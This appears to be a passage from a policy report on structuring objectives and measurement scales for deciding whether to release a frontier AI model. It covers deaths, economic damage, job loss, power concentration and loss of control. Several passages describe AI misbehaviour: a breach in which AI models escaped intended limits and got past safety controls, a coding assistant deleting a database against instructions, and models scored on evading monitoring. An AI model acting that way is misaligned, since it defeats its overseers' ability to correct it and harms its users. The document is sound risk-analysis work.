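Loss of control is an event that may result in deaths, financial losses for businesses, and a partial loss of people's ability to correct AI systems. The deaths and financial losses belong under the objectives for deaths and economic damage. The ability to correct AI systems deserves its own objective because neither of those covers it.

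The Hugging Face breach shows why an analyst should distinguish losing control of an AI system from being permanently unable to switch it off. Many people would call the breach a loss of control, but OpenAI could still deactivate the research model afterwards. An attribute that recorded only whether control had failed would treat the breach the same as a case in which nobody could ever switch the system off.

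When we ask "why" the ability to correct AI systems matters, it seems to be a means, because people need it to prevent later harm. There are still two reasons to treat it as a fundamental objective. First, some people would object to living under systems they could not change, even if those systems treated them well. Second, permanently losing this ability could affect people for centuries, and no forecast of deaths or income covers that long a period.

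The alternative is to treat it purely as a means and forecast the harm that losing it would cause. This is reasonable when the loss is short. If engineers would need three months to withdraw a faulty system, forecasters can estimate the damage during those months, and the decision maker may have no other reason to mind the delay.

### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the hardest of the five to classify. It is a means when people worry about what the powerful will do, such as taking other people's property or imprisoning opponents. It is an end for someone who thinks living under unchecked power is bad even if the rulers are kind. Many people hold both views.

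A decision maker who considers unchecked power both bad in itself and dangerous should have an objective of preventing it, and should count foreseeable deaths and lost income under separate objectives. Anyone who sees power only as a danger could replace this objective with the things that power threatens, such as privacy and civil liberties. There is a precedent in Dillon, Lester and colleagues' (2012) study of domestic intelligence, which treats privacy, civil liberty and security as separate values on which rational people can differ.

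Selected release gives dangerous capabilities to fewer people than full release does, but it also gives a few organisations an advantage over everyone else. A committee that left power off its list would miss one of the main arguments against selected release.

### Economic disruption

"Economic disruption" covers at least three concerns: lost output, hardship and inequality. A cyberattack that closes banks reduces output. An AI model that replaces bookkeepers may raise output while leaving the bookkeepers without work. A loss of $1 billion may be minor if it falls evenly on a whole country but disastrous if it falls on one town. It is better to give each concern its own attribute, because a single attribute for disruption could not describe an outcome in which the country gets richer and many families get poorer.

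These three can still overlap. Lost wages may already be part of lost output, so the hardship objective should cover what the output figure leaves out, such as the stress of long unemployment and the loss of a home. If inequality matters to someone only because it leaves poor people in hardship or gives rich people political power, other objectives in the set already cover those effects, and the analyst can leave inequality out. Someone who dislikes a wide income gap even when nobody is poor should keep it.

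A developer could defend a single monetary total if it expected the government to compensate people who lost their jobs. But the government might not compensate them, and even full compensation may not replace everything people value about their work.

### Weakened safety norms

Suppose a developer releases its model before finishing the tests it promised. Competitors may then feel free to shorten their own tests, and one of them may release a system that kills people several years later. Almost everyone upset by the broken norm is upset because of such later harms. By the comparison test, weakened norms are therefore a means.

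Removing attributes such as safety norms from the set is safe only if the forecasts include the later harms. If the analyst counts deaths for five years after release and a competitor's system kills people in the seventh year, those deaths are left out. The analyst can extend the forecast or keep safety norms as an attribute that represents harm after year five. Keeping the attribute is defensible when nobody can forecast that far, but the people who set the weight on safety norms must leave out harm in the first five years, because the forecast already counts it.

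Some people also think a developer should keep its promises regardless of the consequences. The committee should name this as a separate objective about honesty.

The table below shows how the five original entries connect to the objectives that come out of this process.

| Fundamental objective | Entries on the original list that can affect it |
|---|---|
| Reduce deaths and injuries | Misuse, loss of control, economic disruption, weakened safety norms |
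| Reduce lost output and property damage | Misuse, loss of control, economic disruption, weakened safety norms |
| Reduce hardship from job loss | Economic disruption, concentration of power |
| Keep the ability to correct AI systems | Loss of control, concentration of power, weakened safety norms |
| Prevent unchecked power | Concentration of power, loss of control |

### How the same harm gets counted twice

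Double counting means giving the same harm weight in more than one place. Suppose a committee has one attribute for deaths and another for loss of control. Its members imagine that a typical loss of control would kill about 300 people, so they judge it as bad as 300 deaths. They then compare two outcomes. In one, an AI system escapes, disrupts several hospitals and causes 300 deaths before engineers regain full control. In the other, criminals use the same system to disrupt the same hospitals, also causing 300 deaths.

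On the committee's scales, the escape is as bad as 600 deaths and the criminal attack is as bad as 300. They differ only because the members counted the escape's deaths twice, once as deaths and again when they set the weight on loss of control. In general, if one death has badness w and an event kills k people, the deaths contribute wk. Giving the event a further weight of wk because of those deaths raises the total to 2wk. If the committee also lists weakened safety norms and weights them for the same deaths, the total rises to 3wk.

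Bond and colleagues leave means objectives out of the formula to avoid double counting. Means objectives still affect the result through the probabilities. If full release makes misuse more likely, forecasters will give higher probabilities to outcomes with many deaths, and the expected utility of full release will fall without a separate attribute for misuse. Means objectives also help people design better options. Someone who sees that misuse leads to deaths may suggest a release that withholds the most dangerous capabilities.

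Removing the means does not solve the problem if people bring them back when they set the weights. *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, a study of how people in the Netherlands weighed the effects of lockdown, may be an example. It found that people disliked increases in deaths, lasting physical and mental injuries, educational disadvantage, lasting income loss, taxes, and work pressure in health care. Someone might dislike work pressure out of sympathy for nurses, or because exhausted nurses make fatal mistakes. In the second case, the person's answer about work pressure already includes some of the deaths. The statistics show that people cared about each effect, but not which of these reasons they had for disliking work pressure.

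### Why benefits belong in the set

A list of AI risks does not lead to any objectives about benefits, so the decision maker has to add those objectives deliberately. If every attribute measures harm that the model might do, no option can do better than never releasing it, which scores zero on all of them. Vaccines and ambulances would also be rejected if they were judged only by the harm they might do.

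Precautions also do harm, sometimes of the same kind that they are meant to prevent. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* estimates that delays from US airport screening cost passengers $10 billion in 2009, and that extra road deaths among people who drove to avoid those delays cost another $3 billion. An analyst who counted only deaths from terrorism would have missed the road deaths. Delaying an AI model by six months could cause deaths in a similar way.

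Developers have a financial reason to exaggerate benefits. This is probably the best argument for leaving benefits out of the objectives, but the proper remedy is to get the estimates from independent forecasters. A regulator whose legal duties cover only safety may have to leave assessing the benefits to another body. It can then identify the safest option, but can't conclude from safety alone that this option is best.

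"Benefits" needs the same questioning as the risks. Faster drug discovery is mainly a means to longer and healthier lives, and a military advantage is, for most people, a means to security. Lives the model saves belong under the same objective as deaths it causes, so the analyst can subtract them from the death toll. Extra economic output can offset lost output in the same way. A separate benefits attribute then covers only what is left, such as relief from nonfatal illnesses or scientific knowledge that people value for its own sake.

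A decision maker who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a reason to count the two separately. She can record forgone lives as their own attribute and give them less weight, but she must then leave them out of the main death count.

### Fairness, consent and the welfare of AI systems

Other candidates are less common on lists of AI risks. Each should get an attribute only if the decision maker cares about it after accounting for everything else in the set, and if the options differ in how they affect it.

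Fairness can meet both. Under selected release, security firms and research hospitals get the benefits, while a leak of the model could endanger everyone. If two outcomes have the same number of deaths, the decision maker may still prefer the one in which the people at risk also stood to gain. She then needs an objective for how fairly the risks are distributed. But if she worries that poor families suffer more from the same loss of income, the hardship objective already covers that.

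Consent is more difficult, because it concerns how the decision is made as well as its consequences. No developer can get permission from everyone a pandemic might reach, so the three options may barely differ on consent. The case for including it is stronger if one option involves a legislative vote or public consultation that the decision maker would value even if it led to the same release. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify imposing a risk without consent should treat consent as a rule that excludes some options, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it if it were an attribute.

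An analyst should separate whether an AI system can suffer or be well off at all from whether its suffering would matter to the decision maker if it were real. The first question is uncertain and belongs with the probabilities. If the suffering would matter to her, and she thinks there is a serious chance that it is real, she has reason to include AI welfare among her objectives. The options may well affect it differently, since full release would probably lead to many more running copies, while a delay would mean more months of hostile testing. If she objects to cruelty towards AI systems only because it may make people crueller to one another, their welfare is a means to reducing cruelty between people.

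### Testing the set

A good set of objectives is complete, non-redundant, small, and able to distinguish the options. To check that it is complete, the analyst can describe two outcomes with the same level on every attribute and ask whether anyone prefers one of them. If someone does, their reason points to a missing objective. To check for redundancy, the analyst can ask whether each objective would still matter if all the others stayed fixed.

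An objective on which all the options score the same cannot change their ranking. In a release decision, the electricity for training the model is one example, because the developer has already used it. The committee could leave training electricity out of this decision and still include it when deciding whether to train the next model.

It is hard to make a set of objectives both complete and small. *A multicriteria decision analysis framework for developing and evaluating coastal retreat policy* describes criteria that analysts could divide endlessly. Its model ended up with 15, grouped into five families to make them easier to handle. Bond and colleagues would cut further, and illustrate this with a decision that has 30 objectives, of which 19 help people think of options and only 5 go into the formal analysis. They would leave out even a fundamental objective if it is relatively unimportant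 or its implications are already clear. For a frontier release, the committee should publish which objectives it leaves out, because one that seems minor to a developer may be important to someone who bears the risk.

Homeland security analysts have used similar tests. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) gives a method for comparing threats and natural hazards. In slides about this work, RAND says it chose attributes for completeness, conciseness and uniqueness, which means avoiding double counting. The attributes cover deaths and injuries, economic damage, environmental damage, disruption of critical infrastructure, wellbeing, and essential national functions. Some of these can still overlap, since a power cut disrupts infrastructure and also causes economic damage. This overlap matters more if officials add up the scores than if they only want a description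 of each hazard.

### Comparison with the homeland security model

The closest existing parallel to a set of objectives for AI release may be the value model for homeland security. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2011), in *A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions*, combined objectives, measures, trade-offs and a utility function to help officials divide limited resources among ways of reducing terrorism risk. They also used the model to rate the severity of attacks. In a later chapter with the same title, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2017) give five examples of objectives:

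- minimise deaths from terrorism
- limit damage to infrastructure
- minimise inconvenience to the US public
- protect civil liberties
- minimise the costs of protection.

A bomb and a pathogen both enter the evaluation through their effects on people and property, so none of the five objectives is a type of attack. An AI decision should treat misuse and loss of control the same way. Three of the objectives also cover burdens that security measures can impose. If the evaluation left these burdens out, the strictest security would always look best. Counting forgone benefits serves the same purpose in the release decision.

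The first objective is too narrow if officials read it literally, because people who die driving to avoid airport queues do not die from terrorism. Keeney and von Winterfeldt say that analysts must describe the side effects of countermeasures, so those deaths can still be counted. An AI developer can avoid the problem by writing "reduce deaths" instead of "reduce deaths caused by the model".

The comparison is weaker for the ability to correct AI systems, which has no counterpart among these five objectives. Keeney and von Winterfeldt also write that almost everyone can agree on a complete set of homeland security objectives. Agreement on objectives for AI will probably be harder to reach, because people disagree about whether unchecked power is bad in itself and whether an AI system's welfare matters.

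*Improving Homeland Security with Decision Analysis*, from CREATE, the terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the homeland security list as a preliminary exercise based on a survey and a literature review, and says that interviews with policy makers would follow. Those interviews could well add objectives, since the Seagate executives individually missed many. An AI developer that borrowed the list would need to conduct its own interviews, including some with people outside the company.

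## Measuring deaths, economic damage, job loss and benefits

Once a committee has agreed on objectives such as fewer deaths and less economic damage, it needs a scale for each. The definitions of catastrophic harm that lawmakers and AI developers have already written are a sensible place to start. But most of them are thresholds, which only sort outcomes into two groups. A committee choosing between full release and a six-month delay also has to compare outcomes within each group.

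### What current rules count

OpenAI works with two definitions, each from a different framework. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it complies with the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose AI cover "systemic risks".

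| Rule | Harm to people | Financial harm | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
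| OpenAI's legal-compliance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage or loss | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | No |

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar amount but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

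A capability has to meet four other criteria before OpenAI tracks it most closely. OpenAI must be able to identify how the harm could occur and to measure the capability. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with older tools, such as those available in 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. That last criterion probably excludes job loss, because it usually builds over years and governments can partly remedy it with retraining and benefits.

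The size of the harm isn't enough under SB 53 either. As Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets out, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention
- escape the control of its developer or user.

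If criminals directed each step of an attack on a hospital network and used the model only as an assistant, the attack might fall outside the definition no matter how many patients died.

New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and Gluck calls the resulting definitions of catastrophic risk identical. Gluck wrote before Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, but a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), confirms that this text matches some of California's key definitions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

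The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. Under the code, developers must examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise refers to expected harm "at severe scale" without giving forecasters a number to use.

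OpenAI's definition may soon change, because the rewrite it announced in August 2026 covers the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described new monitoring and security measures but gave no new definition of severe harm. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework when it judged that its Astra model had reached the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers how the company contains, tests and monitors its models. The April 2025 definition therefore still seems to be in force.

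### Why the thresholds are not trade-offs

Dividing the money in each definition by the number of people gives at best a rough price per casualty. For SB 53, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million. OpenAI's amounts are vaguer. If 2,000 people correspond to $200 billion, the price is $100 million. But if "thousands" can mean 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" can mean $200 billion to $900 billion, the price could be anywhere from $22 million to $450 million.

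None of these figures is a value trade-off, because each definition joins its two thresholds with "or". Legislators who write a rule that applies at 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage have decided that either is serious enough to need attention, but they may still think one is much worse than the other.

If the legislators had meant $20 million as a trade-off, they would have written a different rule. Suppose an AI model escapes its developer's control, kills 49 people and destroys $980 million of property. At $20 million per death, the property damage is as bad as another 49 deaths, so the whole incident is as bad as 98. But it does not meet SB 53's threshold, because neither amount passes its own limit. A rule based on the trade-off would add the two together:

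deaths + (property damage ÷ $20 million) > 50

The incident easily passes this test. The actual rule treats 49 deaths with $980 million of damage as less serious than 51 deaths with no damage, which is inconsistent with valuing each death at $20 million.

New York's amendments are another reason not to take the implied price per casualty seriously. The original threshold of 100 people implied $10 million each. The amendments cut the number to 50 but kept the dollar amount, which doubled the implied price to $20 million without anyone having to decide that a life was worth twice as much.

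The rules also have a different purpose from a utility function. The California Legislature states in *California SB 53* (2025) that it intends to create more transparency, so the threshold mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess and report. OpenAI says that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

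### The value of a statistical life

US government agencies assign a dollar value to preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 is $13.7 million. When officials consider a new road-safety rule, they multiply this value by the number of deaths they expect the rule to prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost.

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,370 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death this year. On average one of them would have died, and together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent that death. Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose life the money will save. They estimate the value largely by comparing wages in dangerous jobs with wages in safer but otherwise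 similar ones. It does not measure a person's lifetime earnings, fair compensation for a family, or what someone would pay to escape certain death.

At $13.7 million per death, $1 billion is equivalent to 73 deaths, and 50 deaths to $685 million. The $20 million per death implied by SB 53 is about one and a half times the official value, and the $100 million implied by OpenAI's definition is about seven times. Neither California nor OpenAI set out to put a price on human life, so these gaps don't mean that either cares more about it than the Department of Transportation does.

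A release committee can use the official value to check its own judgements. If its members' answers imply that they would spend only $500,000 to prevent a death, they should be able to explain why they differ so much from the government. But using the value directly has two problems. A worker who takes a dangerous job gets higher pay and has some choice, whereas most people who might die in an AI-assisted attack have neither. The value is also estimated from small risks and makes little sense for enormous losses. Ten million deaths at $13.7 million each come to $137 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

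People in poor countries spend less on safety because they have less money, so basing the value on their spending would count their deaths for less. The U.S. Department of Transportation avoids this problem among Americans by using one value for rich and poor. A developer whose model could cause deaths anywhere has a good reason to do the same worldwide.

The official value can also lead to double counting. A worker deciding how much to pay for safety already considers the income she would lose by dying, so an analyst who applies the value to her death should leave her future wages out of the economic damage.

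### Unit, window, population and baseline

"Deaths" is too vague to be an attribute. Two forecasters could give very different answers because one counts only Americans and the other counts everyone, or because one stops after a year. Each scale needs a unit, a time window, a population and a baseline, which is the course of events against which forecasters measure the change. A committee could begin with these:

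| Attribute | Unit | Time window | Population | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Deaths caused minus deaths prevented | Five years from the decision | Everyone in the world | The developer does not release the model |
| Nonfatal injury and illness | Years of healthy life lost minus years gained | Same | Same | Same |
| Economic damage and income | Losses minus gains, in 2026 dollars | Same | Same, with a separate figure for each major region | Same |
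| Job loss | Extra person-years of involuntary unemployment | Same | Adults who want to work, in countries with usable employment data | Same |

All the windows start on the date of the decision. If they started on the date of release, the window for a six-month delay would begin and end six months later than the window for immediate release. The later window would exclude patients who died while waiting for the model, which would make the delay look better than it is.

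The baseline should describe the world as it will be if the new model isn't released, including other developers' models. Suppose attackers would kill 300 people over five years with a competitor's model, and 340 if they could also use the new one. Releasing the new model then adds 40 deaths. OpenAI defines some of its biological and chemical thresholds relative to the tools available in 2021, when no comparable model existed. That baseline is sensible for deciding whether a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but using it here could attribute all 340 deaths to the release. SB 53 is closer to what the committee needs in one respect, because it excludes the risk from information a model provides if people can already get it in a similar form from a public source.

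If the baseline includes a competitor's model, every developer could say that someone else would have caused most of the harm. If three developers each reason this way, they may together release something that none would have released alone. Forecasters should therefore include the effect of a release on what competitors do, and give a probability that the competitor's model will be available instead of assuming it will be.

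A five-year window is a compromise, because a longer window captures more of the consequences but forecasts become less accurate further into the future. A committee that chooses five years should check whether one kind of consequence tends to occur after the window ends, as medical benefits often do.

### Deaths and injuries

SB 53 gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. This makes the law simpler to apply, since nobody needs to know if a patient in intensive care will survive before deciding whether an incident counts. But equal weighting is a poor measure of value, because an explosion that breaks 60 people's legs would meet the casualty threshold while one that kills 49 people would not.

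The Department of Transportation values an injury that doctors class as "serious", such as a broken thigh bone, at 0.105 of a death, and a "critical" one at 0.593. By this measure, the 60 broken legs are as bad as 6.3 deaths. A single count of casualties also distorts the value of a life implied by SB 53. If all 50 people suffered serious injuries and nobody died, $20 million per injury would imply $190 million per death.

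Counting years of healthy life puts injuries and illnesses on the same scale. Health economists call the unit a quality-adjusted life year. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as less, depending on how bad people judge the illness to be. If a treatment raises a patient's quality of life from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years, it adds the equivalent of two healthy years.

Deaths could go on this scale too, but a death at 20 would then count for many more years than a death at 80. Some committees will want that and others will find it unjust. A committee that keeps deaths separate, as in the table above, should have forecasters leave fatal injuries out of the healthy years lost, so that they don't count each death under both attributes.

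### Many small harms

SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. An incident that kills 51 people meets it, but ten separate incidents that each kill 40 do not, although together they kill 400. Likewise, if AI systems carry out 2,000 separate frauds that each cost the victims $1 million, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes close to the monetary threshold.

This matters a great deal for release decisions because a widely used model can do harm through many small incidents. Suppose 100 million people ask a model for medical advice each year and one in a million dies because the advice is wrong. That is 100 deaths a year, or 500 in five years. Each may look like an isolated mistake, and a committee that used the legal threshold as its attribute would count none of them.

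California and New York do collect information about some smaller harms. According to Gluck, both laws require developers to report even one death or injury that results from losing control of a frontier model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, and New York gives them 72 hours. Fraud by ordinary users, or a death from bad medical advice, would usually fall outside these categories.

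Legislators have a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. Investigators can trace one large attack to its cause more easily than thousands of minor losses, and a person harmed by a faulty product can often sue. A law on catastrophes also doesn't have to cover every harm. The committee, however, has to compare the total consequences of its options, and a death matters just as much to the victim's family whether or not 50 other people died with her. If the committee thinks 50 deaths in one incident are worse than 50 separate deaths, it can express this in the utility function and still record every death.

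### Economic damage

OpenAI counts economic damage, which is broader than the property damage that SB 53 counts. A cyberattack that closes banks may destroy no property, so an attribute for economic damage should include lost output as well as the cost of repairing or replacing what an attack destroys.

SB 53 also excludes any fall in the value of equity (company shares). A California State Assembly analysis lists this exclusion among the bill's amendments. An analyst should usually make the same exclusion. If a cyberattack destroys a factory worth $1 billion, the total value of the owner's shares may fall by $1 billion because the factory is gone, so counting both would double the loss.

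Share prices can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. In January 2025, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. Investors had learned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a capable model cheaply, and feared that developers would need fewer chips. The fall damaged no property, and many businesses stood to gain from cheaper AI. A committee that counted falls in share prices as damage would have recorded nearly 600 times SB 53's threshold for property damage. It would also have a reason to reject its own company's model if the model was good enough to lower a competitor's share price.

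Some falls in share prices reflect real harm, for instance when customers abandon a company that leaked their medical records. The analyst can count what the customers and the company actually lost, such as the cost of identity theft and of rebuilding the records.

Theft is harder to classify. If a criminal uses the model to steal $1 million from a pensioner, total wealth barely changes, apart from the cost of the investigation and of better locks, so a strict count of economic output would miss most of the harm. Few people would want the committee to let the thief's gain cancel the pensioner's loss. The simplest solution is to count the victim's loss in full and leave out the thief's gain, as SB 53 in effect does when it counts lost property.

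The unit for economic damage should be dollars of a fixed year, because inflation otherwise changes what the scale means. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today. If legislators leave SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage unchanged, it will become easier to reach every year, while the threshold of 50 people will stay the same.

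### Job loss

None of these rules sets a threshold for job loss, and lost wages probably don't count as damaged property in California.

Job loss can be measured in person-years of involuntary unemployment. One person-year means that one person who wants to work goes without a job for a year. The most obvious scale, the number of jobs lost, treats a bookkeeper who finds new work in two weeks the same as one who never works again. If 10,000 bookkeepers lose their jobs and each takes six months to find another, the total is 5,000 person-years. Someone who retires early by choice adds nothing, and someone who wants full-time work but can only find half-time work adds half a person-year for each year this lasts. New jobs reduce the total if they help unemployed people find work sooner.

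The baseline is especially important for measuring job loss, because US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Forecasters have to estimate the extra unemployment that releasing an AI model would cause. An employer's claim that it cut jobs because of AI is weak evidence of this effect, since the employer may have planned the cuts anyway.

Counting layoffs also leaves out part of the harm, because employers can reduce their workforce by not hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published in August 2025, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

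The study's result is a warning about who might lose work, but a committee can't use it to calculate person-years of involuntary unemployment. Suppose 100,000 young people would have worked in an exposed occupation and 13,000 of those jobs disappear. If 9,000 of the people who would have held them find other jobs immediately and 4,000 search for six months, involuntary unemployment rises by 2,000 person-years. If all 13,000 search for a year, it rises by 13,000. The occupation's payroll figures are the same in both cases. The study also can't fully separate AI from other reasons employers stopped hiring young people, and it covers the effect of AI in general, whereas the committee needs the effect of releasing one more model.

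Person-years of unemployment don't distinguish many short spells from a few long ones. The total is 1,000 person-years whether 12,000 people are out of work for a month or 200 people are out of work for five years. The second group is likely to suffer far more, because savings run out and employers become suspicious of a long gap. A committee can record unemployment lasting more than a year as a separate attribute, but it should then count each person-year under only one of the two attributes.

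Where lost wages reflect lost output, economic damage already covers them, so the weight on a person-year should reflect only the remaining hardship.

### Income and health benefits

A benefit needs the same four specifications as a harm. Revenue is a poor measure of how much better off people are, though developers tend to have good figures for their own. Suppose a hospital pays $10 million for access to a model and saves staff time worth $30 million. If running the model uses $4 million of electricity and computing, the economic gain is $26 million. The $10 million fee only determines how the hospital and the developer share that gain. The gain is real only if the staff use the saved time for other work, such as treating more patients. If the hospital dismisses them and they cannot find other jobs, the saved time produces nothing, and their unemployment also counts under job loss.

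Health benefits are harder to fit into a five-year window. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, while a criminal can misuse a model on the day of release. Suppose drugs developed with the model's help would save 2,000 lives a year from the tenth year, and a six-month delay in release would delay all of them by six months. About 1,000 more people would die, all of them after the five-year window. Extending the window only for benefits would favour release, so the committee could either extend it to 15 years for all deaths or keep it at five and add a separate estimate of later deaths, including those from misuse.

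The figure of 1,000 lives is also an upper limit. If the slowest step is a clinical trial or a regulator's review, getting the model six months earlier may bring the drug forward by only a few weeks. Another developer's model might find the same drug, in which case the lives saved should be counted in the baseline.

The lives a model saves and the deaths it causes belong on the same scale. A death from delayed treatment is as great a loss as a death from a cyberattack. Putting lives saved and deaths caused on different scales makes it easy to give them different weights by accident. If committee members think of a terrorist attack when they weight misuse deaths, and of a graph in a sales presentation when they weight lives saved, they may value one life at ten times the other.

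The analyst must do the subtraction separately within each possible outcome. Suppose the model will save 1,000 lives whatever happens, and there is a 1 per cent chance that misuse will kill 50,000 people. In the likely outcome, net deaths are −1,000. In the unlikely one, they are 49,000. The average is

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 49,000 = −500

so on average release saves 500 lives. A committee that saw only this average would have no idea that it was accepting a 1 per cent chance of 49,000 net deaths. If it considers large disasters disproportionately bad, it may still reject the release.

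The committee should also publish deaths caused and deaths prevented alongside the net figure. Forecasters may know much more about one than the other, and the people who die in an attack are rarely those a new drug would have saved.

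## Measuring loss of control, concentration of power and weakened safety norms

There is no natural unit for loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power or a weaker expectation that developers will finish their tests, as there is for deaths, financial losses or time spent unemployed. To include these outcomes, a committee has to choose a proxy, such as a company's market share, or construct a scale by describing a set of levels.

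*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It notes that even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail has technically escaped control. Early writing on AI safety often used a simpler yes-or-no distinction, in which a capable system either stays under human control or doesn't.

### Writing levels that people can agree on

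Each level should describe facts that an outsider could check. For example, "engineers took more than a day to stop the system" is better than "serious loss of control", because an outsider can check it in the logs, while people may disagree about what counts as serious.

Each outcome must also fall into exactly one level. To ensure this, raters start at the worst level, work down, and stop at the first description that fits. The lowest level includes every outcome that fits none of the others.

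Before using the scale, the committee should ask two people to rate the same written cases without talking to each other. The percentage of cases on which they agree can make a scale look better than it is. Suppose each rater puts 16 of 20 cases at level 0 and the other 4 at level 1, and they agree on 16 cases, or 80 per cent. Two people who handed out the same numbers of 0s and 1s at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

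κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters did much worse than 80 per cent suggests. The committee should then find out which words the raters read differently and rewrite them. It should not average ratings of 1 and 3 to get 2, because neither rater thought the level 2 description fitted the case.

### What the published gradings measure

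The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice uses the term more broadly, to cover people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding assistant that deleted a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. The incident could fit the EU's wording but not the international report's, because the users easily regained control. In a release committee's assessment, the lost data belongs under economic damage because people could still correct the assistant afterwards.

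*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates "extremely costly" cases from "impossible" ones. It sorts attempts to contain a hostile AI system into three classes by what they require: isolating the system, shutting down networks and data centres, or cutting off power and accepting catastrophic side effects. These classes are useful for a constructed scale because anyone can observe whether a government has cut off the power. "Impossible" is harder to use because engineers can observe only that every method so far has failed, not that every future method will.

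Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then proposed three categories:

- deviation, which does limited harm and is easy to contain
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage but which people can eventually contain
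- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues classified eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded loss of control and four as strict. The categories are sensible, but the measurements behind them would not work as an outcome attribute. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a loss of control that is mild but long-lasting. A committee that already records economic damage would also count that damage twice.

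*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. The levels combine the source of the evidence, the frequency of incidents and the severity of harm, and many of their conditions are joined by "and/or". A rater could put the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face at level 2, as an isolated incident, or at level 4, because the AI models acted outside their intended limits and got past safety controls. This overlap may be acceptable in an early-warning system for officials, but it would make expected utilities depend on the rater.

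Some researchers score the AI model instead of the outcome. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models for misaligned motives, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three results. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often a model achieved a harmful goal undetected in 400 simulated cases. Thirteen models is a small sample, and evading monitoring was part of both the score and the definition of failure, which probably raised the correlation. Even a perfect score of this kind would help forecasters estimate only how likely a model is to escape control, not how bad the escape would be.

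Forecasters would still have to adjust such a score for each release option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the risk also depends on how important the systems around the model are, what resources the model can reach and what it has permission to do.

### A scale for the ability to correct AI systems

On the scale below, an AI system counts as out of control from its first act outside its authorised limits until someone stops or corrects it. It also counts as out of control while nobody could change it or switch it off without losing an essential service, meaning electricity, water, payments, hospitals, communications or defence.

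| Level | What an observer would find in the five years after the decision |
|---|---|
| 4 | AI systems that run or disrupt essential services in several countries are still out of control at the end, and every attempt to correct them has failed. |
| 3 | An AI system that runs or disrupts an essential service is out of control for more than a year. |
| 2 | An AI system that runs or disrupts an essential service is out of control for more than a day. |
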